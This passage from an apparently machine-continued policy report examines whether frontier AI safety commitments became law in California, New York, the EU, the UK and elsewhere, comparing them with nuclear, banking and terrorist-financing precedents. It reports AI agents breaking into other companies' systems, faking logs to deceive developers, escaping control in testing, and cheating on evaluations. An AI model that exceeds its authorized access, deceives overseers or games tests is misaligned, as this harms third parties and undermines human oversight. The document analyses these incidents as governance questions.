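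If finding evidence on July 18 or 19 counts as discovery, OpenAI's report was due by August 2 or 3. If OpenAI discovered the deception only when someone noticed the faked logs, the deadline was later. OpenAI's public blog post came well within the 15 days, but it does not count as a report to the emergency office.

**Europe.** The clearest duty to report came from the Code, which OpenAI had signed. An attack by a developer's own model on another company's production systems fits the ordinary meaning of a "serious cybersecurity breach", so OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. OpenAI could object that the Act covers only models on the EU market and that one of the two models was unreleased. But the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, OpenAI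 could not treat the test version as a separate, uncovered model.

The Act alone requires less than the Code. It does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a company outside the Code would have to report the intrusion only if it had consequences such as serious harm to property or a violation of rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission also could not have fined anyone in July, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

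| Law | In force in July 2026? | Would it require a report? | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Arguable; the state decided it did not | August 2 or 3 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Arguable, on the same definition | July 21 or 22, had it applied |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No; the governor had signed it on July 6 | Arguable, on the same definition | July 21 or 22, had it applied |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Yes, on the most natural reading | July 23 or 24 |
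| EU AI Act without the Code | Yes, but without fines | Only if the intrusion caused one of the listed harms | Without undue delay |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, with a grace period for fines | A duty to monitor and respond, for models above the threshold | No deadline in the act |

New York and Illinois require a report earlier, once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but that rule would not have settled the matter. Reasonable belief is enough when the developer is unsure what happened, but here the main doubt is whether the known facts meet the legal definition.

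### Reports filed so far

No public count of filings appears to exist for California or the EU. California's emergency office runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Developers also submit their routine summaries there. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, but it will cover only critical safety incidents the office has reviewed, so events below that threshold may never appear in it.

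At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A count of zero incident reports would not show whether companies were complying, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies were ignoring the law.

In the EU, signatories report incidents to the AI Office, and nobody has to publish the reports. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the July attack, but KQED's account doesn't name those authorities. The public therefore doesn't know whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

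Most of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosure and journalism. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover these events either, according to Mission Local.

Voluntary disclosure also lets a company set the limits of an inquiry. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation of the attack, according to Mission Local. The complaint he filed against OpenAI in November may reveal facts that no incident report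 would have contained.

### Near misses and the danger of too many reports

Under the state definitions, a developer must report only after it has established that its model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena argue that this order is backwards, because officials want reports partly to help them work out such things. The definitions based on harm have a different weakness, since a government would almost certainly learn that an AI system had killed 50 people without a confidential report.

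The earlier bills were broader. Under SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a model acting on its own without a user's request would have been a reportable incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under that bill too.

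One argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could bring in so many reports that officials overlook a serious incident. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted, a state emergency office could receive thousands of reports. A spokesperson for California's office similarly told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

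Cost is another concern, though more for monitoring models than for filing reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state in August to extend it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins. It said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he also thought they might be necessary.

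The risk of overload is a good reason to limit urgent reports, but not to exclude near misses altogether. Arnold and Llerena would require quick notice of the worst events and let companies report the rest periodically, in anonymized and aggregated form. If a quick report would distract engineers from containing the problem, a company could send a brief notice and explain later.

Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask each company how often in the past year its agents acted outside their authorized boundaries, for instance by escaping a sandbox or disabling monitoring. A state legislature could require that figure every quarter without overwhelming anyone, using the existing routine summaries of risk from internal use. Because companies that looked harder would report more events, the rule would also need a minimum standard of monitoring, roughly as OpenAI proposed.

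Officials would also have to pass the information on. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to share incident reports with other parts of government, but those clauses don't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's clause covers both the reports and the summaries. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the questions California has not settled, and calls on the state to ensure that the government receives enough of it.

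In September, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But he cannot change a statutory definition by order, and SB 53's required yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not of incidents. New York may be able to move faster, because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

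### Outcomes for incident reporting

In Seoul, the companies' practice was to work toward information sharing. The table lists this as a promise to share information about incidents, which is how the earlier Hiroshima code was worded.

| Jurisdiction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California | Kept | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, though only large ones face a fine |
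| New York | Kept, from January 1, 2027 | Same incidents, with a shorter deadline and an earlier trigger |
| Illinois | Kept, from January 1, 2027 | Same incidents, with reports also going to the Attorney General |
| European Union | Kept | The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents; the Code sets the deadlines |
| South Korea | Narrowed | Operators must prepare for incidents and report on their safety measures, but the act sets no deadline for reporting a particular event |
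| United States (federal) | Dropped | No federal law requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models |
| United Kingdom | Dropped | No statute requires such reports |

California's rating of "kept" reflects how little the companies had promised. They had agreed only to work toward sharing information, so a statute could easily go further than that without clearly covering the attack on Hugging Face.

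## Where commitments stalled, were repealed or went unenforced

Any explanation of why some summit promises became law must also account for the places where they did not. A government may never enact a duty, or it may enact one and then repeal it, postpone it or leave it unenforced. A company may notice little difference between these outcomes, since it pays no fine in any of them, but they differ greatly as evidence. If a government promises a bill for two years and never introduces it, the bill probably lacked support. We can infer almost nothing from a fining power that has gone unused for four months.

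| Measure | Fate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, bill on the most powerful AI models | Never enacted | Not introduced; no timetable |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Never enacted | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Japan, binding duties for developers | Never enacted | The 2025 AI law has no penalties |
| China, binding duties on catastrophic risk | Never enacted | Official guidance and industry pledges |
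| US Senate, AI Safety Board bill | Never enacted | Blocked on September 29, 2026 |
| US, reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Repealed | Revoked in January 2025 |
| South Korea, fines under the AI Basic Act | Delayed | Grace period runs into January 2027 |
| EU, duties for high-risk AI systems | Delayed | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Fines possible since August 2, 2026; none known |
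| California, SB 53 | In force | No known penalty |

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which Jones (2026) quotes in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Within weeks of the election, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out a British government's legislative plans. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

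The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had explained the government's thinking that February, in evidence that the Joint Committee on Human Rights published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that ministers should look for specific harms and close specific gaps. When a member asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release, he cited only the rules on automated decision-making. He said most other regulators check compliance afterward.

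Narayan also saw no reason to change the design of the AI Security Institute, because its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally". That was a fair point in February, but it became much weaker in September, when the institute temporarily lost early access to American models at the White House's request.

The minister best placed to turn the Bletchley promises into law called the summit a remarkable moment of British leadership, but also "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risk. He preferred the New Delhi summit's attention to harms that people already experience, and therefore thought the debate had rightly moved on.

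Pressure for a bill grew after Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026. On September 8 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government support.

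The following week the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and remedies for people whom AI systems harm. Its examples include sexualized deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. Parliament could pass a law addressing these concerns without making most of the Seoul Commitments binding.

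Ministers did not commit to anything. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterward, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centers to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. Even a ban on training in Britain would not stop companies from selling models there that they had trained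 elsewhere.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave the most direct assessment on November 18, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and listed ten gaps. Six of them correspond closely to promises that companies or governments made at Bletchley or Seoul.

| Gap the committee identified | Corresponding promise |
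|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Seoul Commitment II, and the ministers' plan for thresholds |
| No statutory power to get access to models | The companies' promise to let the British institute test their models |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Seoul Commitment VIII |
| No safety evidence required before release | Seoul Commitment I |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The Seoul best practice on sharing information |
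| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Seoul Commitment IV |

The other four concern internal use and containment, irreversible releases, liability, and whistleblowers. Three years after the Bletchley summit, a UK parliamentary committee was recommending much of what the summits had already promised.

Burnham answered on November 30, before the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and the government has set no timetable for one. Its formal reply to the human rights committee, ten days earlier, had stressed the role of existing regulators. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, the Manchester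 Compact: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for good. In Byrne's (2026) transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He hopes the G20 countries will agree the compact at their summit in November 2027.

One argument for this order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a medium-sized market that acts alone may find developers releasing their models there late or not at all. But the EU and South Korea already bind foreign developers that sell to their residents, so jurisdiction alone cannot explain why Britain hasn't. The compact also repeats much of what governments and companies agreed in 2023 and 2024. If the G20 countries sign it on schedule, Britain will have taken four years to move from one non-binding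 text to another. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

The one bill he did promise to pass, on cyber security and resilience, would extend its rules to data centers and managed IT providers and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would protect the targets of AI-assisted attacks but would not require the developer of the model used in an attack to report anything. Ministers could use the bill to add further requirements, though Business Quarter reports that Burnham admitted it does not fully deal with AI.

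### Canada, Japan and China

Canada came closer to binding law than Britain. In June 2022, its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act covered "high-impact" systems, and in late 2023 the minister proposed amendments to add duties for general-purpose AI systems. A Commons committee was still working on C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended on January 6, 2025, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill.

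Canada's bill was introduced more than a year before the Bletchley summit, so the summit could at most have helped it pass. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, not because Parliament voted it down, so its failure is weak evidence about whether legislators oppose frontier rules. Canada was left with a safety institute and a voluntary code on advanced generative AI from September 2023, so its Seoul promises on risk assessment and testing are classified here as moved to guidance.

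Under Japan's AI law of May 2025, businesses are asked to try to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but they can't fine a company that ignores them. This approach is consistent with Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process as G7 chair in 2023. Japan's commitments also became guidance by design, whereas in Canada an accident of timing was part of the reason.

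China is harder to classify because it has binding AI rules, but they mostly concern the content that models produce for the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The main texts on catastrophic misuse and loss of control are a governance framework that a state standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, and a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. DeepSeek, which never joined the Seoul Commitments, was among the 17.

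A Chinese regulator could probably enforce much of this guidance informally, since few companies there would defy an official request. It still counts as "moved to guidance" under the four questions used here, because no published law lets an outsider penalize a developer for ignoring the guidance. That label may understate how much the guidance matters in practice.

### Two blocked bills in the US Senate

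In September 2026, Republican senators blocked two Senate attempts to fast-track bills that would have imposed binding safeguards on frontier developers, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Two AI safety bills stalled in the US Senate. Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, but the Senate blocked it (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner would have created an AI Safety Board and required developers to submit reports and provide access to their models. It would also have written into law the testing that American officials now do by agreement. A Republican objected to the bill on September 29, and Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, *Warner vows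 to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

Unanimous consent skips committee work and lengthy debate, but a single objection defeats it, so the two objections don't show how a majority would have voted. Negotiators from both parties could not agree on a text of their own, which is better evidence of the bills' prospects. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the same day, September 29, that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

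Six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House the same day. Earlier that month, according to Lau and colleagues, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile pledged to slow development, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. Those concessions are larger than any of the bills would have required in normal times, but the companies can withdraw them whenever they like.

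### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a binding federal duty under Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, so the duty cannot have come from the summit.

The order could bind companies as well as officials because Biden based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the measures protecting the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, so the order could have covered the specialized biological tools that all three state laws leave out.

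Critics argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure steel and weapons, and that using it to collect safety reports on software stretched the law too far. No court settled the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when the administration changed.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, as the Republican platform had promised. This required only his signature. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to reinstate the duty just as quickly. Companies would then face the same doubts about its legal basis and how long it would last.

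The federal duty is the only measure covered here that was clearly repealed. New York's legislators replaced their short-lived ban on unreasonably dangerous models with another frontier AI law, but nothing replaced the federal duty until Trump set up a voluntary review in June 2026.

### Grace periods and postponements

The grace period for fines under South Korea's AI Basic Act ends in January 2027 at the earliest. The fines are small and hard to incur, so the delay matters less for frontier developers than it may appear. During the grace period, the ministry can still explain what it expects and ask for reports. The strength of the safety duties will depend more on whether the ministry carries out inspections.

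The EU's delay is larger but affects other parts of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Some of these duties now start on December 2, 2027, and others on August 2, 2028. The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, the Commission's power to fine their developers, or the 2027 deadline for older models.

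The Commission's November 2025 proposal would even have expanded its powers in one area, by letting its AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Headlines about Europe "delaying the AI Act" are therefore misleading about frontier risk. European politicians relaxed the rules that affect thousands of ordinary businesses but did not change those that affect a handful of large developers. One plausible reason is that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models already existed, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

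### Federal attempts to override state laws

The three state laws face a different threat, since federal law can override them. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every such move since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The argument is strong for executive orders. A president can order government lawyers to sue, but only a court can strike down a state law, and it needs a basis in the Constitution or federal legislation. The argument is less certain for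 agencies. If Congress has given an agency power over a subject, the agency's regulations can sometimes displace state law, depending on the statute it relies on.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also write existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

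Senate negotiators were considering a different bargain in September. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and given the federal government power to block unsafe models, a power that none of the state laws contains. California would have lost its disclosure rules, but American law would have moved closer to the promise to stop. Whether pre-emption is a defeat for the summit commitments therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

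As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither draft, and the state frontier laws remain in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, although she thinks a federal standard has become possible. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, which gives both parties a reason to keep bargaining over pre-emption.

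### Enforcement so far

The European Commission appears to have fined no developer of a general-purpose model since it gained the power in August. A fine this soon would be surprising, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. Under the EU's other technology laws, this has often taken a year or more. A company may also change its behavior after a private request, which would count as successful enforcement but leave no public record.

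SB 53 has been in force for eleven months with no publicly known penalties, although the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers and the attack on Hugging Face were both opportunities for the state to test the law.

When California did act, Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older law. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents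 during testing but had disclosed only 27.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

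The state sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. However, the state is also asking the court to make the defendants repay improperly obtained money, surrender any profits from the alleged practices, and stop those practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order that changes how it tests its models could matter far more than a fine.

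A violation of the older Unfair Competition Law is probably also easier to prove. To show a failure to report under SB 53, Bonta would have to prove that the attack met a narrow definition, and the state's own emergency office thinks it did not. SB 53 also bans false statements, but it exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed. The state's lawyers may still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the older law.

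Federal officials have taken a similar route. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which Congress wrote to cover all sellers. It may obtain some of the information that Executive Order 14110 would have supplied routinely, but only from the companies it has chosen to investigate, and only after something has gone wrong.

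Florida's effort is the most ambitious. Lau and colleagues report that the state is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, the restriction would come closer to Seoul Commitment IV than any provision of the three state frontier laws does.

In every known case so far, authorities have relied on older general law rather than directly on the duties that resemble the summit promises. The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June also came from older general law. The new duties may have helped indirectly, for instance by making companies put specific claims in writing that a prosecutor can later compare with their conduct. A deception case requires a statement that can be challenged, and SB 53 requires large developers to keep making such statements.

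## How non-binding rules became law in other fields

The Seoul Commitments are two and a half years old, so their record is too short to show which kinds of promise last. Governments have been turning non-binding rules into law for much longer in other fields, and researchers have studied some of the results closely.

| Field | Soft text | Binding result | Interval | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
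| Nuclear accidents | Guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), January 1985 | Treaty on early notification, September 1986 | 20 months | Chernobyl |
| Bank capital | Basel accord, July 1988 | National rules in more than 100 countries | From six months to about a decade | The 1982 debt crisis, then American pressure for equal rules |
| Terrorist financing | Special recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), October 2001 | Strong criminal laws in more than 100 countries by about 2015 | About 14 years | The September 11 attacks, then public listing from 2010 |
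| Hazardous chemicals | Voluntary consent procedure, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, September 1998 | Nine years, plus more than five until it took effect | No single event |
| Infant formula | World Health Organization (WHO) code, May 1981 | Some legal measures in 144 countries by 2022 | Five years in the Philippines; unfinished elsewhere | A consumer boycott |
| Multinational companies | United Nations draft code, negotiated from 1977 | None | Abandoned in 1992 | A scandal over a company's interference in Chile |

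The nuclear and chemical rules became treaties, while governments wrote the rules on banks, terrorist financing and infant formula into national law. The frontier AI laws fit the second pattern, since no summit promise has become a treaty.

### Why governments choose soft law

The standard account is Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), which treats the choice between binding and non-binding agreements as a trade-off. A binding agreement makes a promise more believable because breaking it has more serious consequences, and it usually gives somebody the authority to settle disputes about its meaning. But it takes longer to negotiate and ratify, and each government gives up some control over its own affairs. Abbott and Snidal call this loss a sovereignty cost and expect it to be highest where national security is at stake.

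Soft law is attractive when those costs are high or when nobody yet knows how a rule will work. Governments can try a rule, learn from it and revise it without a new treaty. Pasqua makes the same point about AI, describing soft law as a "living laboratory" for rules that legislators may later adopt. But Abbott and Snidal did not think every soft rule would become law. If a non-binding rule already does what governments want, they have little reason to negotiate a binding one.

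In *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue that binding ("hard") and non-binding ("soft") law reinforce each other mainly when powerful states want roughly the same thing. When those states disagree about who should bear the costs, they use one kind of law to weaken the other. Their main example is genetically modified food. The United States relied on binding trade rules, and the European Union promoted more cautious norms elsewhere to counter them. The conflict also changed existing soft law. International food standards had been fairly technical until 1995, when new trade rules gave them legal weight. Governments then fought harder over the standards' wording, because a concession could lead them to lose a trade dispute.

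Courts can also turn soft law into binding law. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that judges in negligence cases often look at what similar companies normally do. A safety practice that most of an industry adopts voluntarily can therefore become the standard of care even for a company that never adopted it.

### Nuclear accidents

In the mid-1960s, IAEA member states considered a treaty on emergency assistance and decided it was unattainable. Interest revived after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), governments still thought a treaty would take too long, so they decided to develop advisory norms that negotiators might use later.

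In the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), experts from 19 member states, including the Soviet Union, recommended that neighboring countries agree to warn each other of certain accidents. An event would be reportable if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and the release could be of "radiological safety significance". The guidelines also covered practical matters, such as round-the-clock contact points and how to handle language differences between the two countries.

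Fifteen months later, on April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government made no public announcement until April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Soviet experts had helped write the guidelines, but the guidelines were not binding.

The IAEA's board called a special session and convened government experts. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* reports that within five weeks, by mid-August, experts from 62 countries had drafted one treaty on notification and another on assistance. Governments adopted both on September 26, and the notification treaty took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

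The evidence that the treaty was based on the guidelines is unusually good. The same agency produced both texts, and the treaty applies to releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, an odd phrase that the experts had also used. The evidence for what triggered the treaty is also strong, because governments wrote it in a summer after avoiding one for seven years.

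Three Mile Island did not have that effect, although it was a frightening accident in a powerful country. It did little harm outside the plant and none across a border, so governments could keep treating reactor safety as a domestic matter. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, writes that after 1986, countries with nuclear plants and countries that an accident might affect believed they had a common interest.

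In 1972 the IAEA also issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft. Without a disaster to prompt them, governments took until 1979 to adopt a treaty on the subject, and it did not take effect until February 1987.

Even after Chernobyl, governments moved quickly only on the least expensive duties, such as telling neighbors about an accident, which costs far less than rebuilding a reactor. They did not adopt a binding convention on plant safety until 1994. The notification treaty also covered only accidents. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended extending it to all nuclear incidents, an early version of the dispute over near misses in AI.

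### Bank capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. In July 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from rich countries, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so the same amount required $4 million. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

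The accord was not a treaty, and the committee could not punish a country that ignored it. American regulators adopted final rules in January 1989, and the European Community made similar ratios binding on its members that December. Quillin, who has studied the accord's negotiation and effects, reports that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although nobody had organized a systematic campaign to spread it.

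The accord grew largely out of American politics. After several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress wanted banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, would then undercut them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard, which gave other financial centers a reason to negotiate before the two largest imposed it on them.

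It is harder to explain why dozens of countries that had no part in negotiating the accord then adopted it. Ho (2002), in *Compliance and International Soft Law*, used data on 107 countries to test which economic and political characteristics were associated with implementation. He found that market forces only partly explained countries' decisions. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement the accord, which was one of his most robust results. He also found some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely.

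Ho's most surprising result is that countries that had suffered a banking crisis were less likely to implement the accord. If governments learned from disaster, they should have been more likely to. One possible reason is that a country whose banks have just lost their capital can't easily demand that they hold more. Whatever the explanation, the result is evidence against generalizing from Chernobyl. Ho's comparison can't prove that democracy caused implementation, since democracies differ from other countries in many ways, but it does test the idea on countries that didn't implement the accord as well as those that did.

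The role of markets is also disputed. The usual explanation is that investors and lenders prefer banks that meet the accord's standard, so governments adopt it without being told to. Chey (2007) argues in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards* that South Korea and Taiwan adopted the accord because they feared that foreign authorities would shut Korean and Taiwanese banks out of their markets. If he is right, the pressure came from other governments, and the accord had more enforcement behind it than its text suggests.

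The rule was also easier to adopt than to apply fully. The accord left room for interpretation, and Quillin (2004), in *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, found that among 18 developed countries, those with weak earlier rules tended to choose lenient interpretations. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards*, doubted that international institutions had much interest in exposing how often East Asian countries fell short of financial standards they claimed to meet.

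Later versions of the accord were much more complicated and spread less well. Jones and Zeitz found that most countries outside the committee have adopted Basel II and III shallowly and very selectively. They blame the standards' complexity and the lack of supporting institutions, such as credit rating agencies. Even the United States, which had helped write the rules, struggled with them. *US Implementation of Basel II* describes years of congressional hearings, delays and substantial changes before regulators put the second accord into effect.

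### Terrorist financing

The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It had 16 members at first, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, and has fewer than 50 now. It issues non-binding recommendations, and in October 2001 it added a set on terrorist financing.

Governments were also under pressure from the UN Security Council, which had adopted Resolution 1373 a month before these recommendations. The resolution legally requires every country to make financing terrorism a crime. Fewer than 10 countries had such laws in 2001, according to Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Many governments then passed laws with large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. About six years later, more than 100 did. Most of the change therefore came after the binding resolution had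 been in force for eight years.

In between, the FATF had started a new public list of countries that fell short. Experts evaluate each country against the recommendations, and a country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing but first gets some time to improve. If it does too little, the FATF names it and describes what it must fix to get off the list.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. She attributes this to banks, which face heavy fines if they fail to check risky customers and can use the list as a simple way to decide which countries are risky. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. The country's own bankers then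 lobby their government for stricter regulation, which bankers seldom do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were among those asking for stricter rules.

In a later talk about her book on the subject, Morse said that almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over the same length of time. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed, were slower than many listed countries.

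Being listed by the FATF probably had some effect on countries' legislation, since a country usually has to fix its law to leave the list. The FATF didn't choose countries at random. None of those it listed had a strong law in 2009, so all of them had room to improve. But about 80% of the countries it didn't list also lacked a strong law, and most of them stayed that way.

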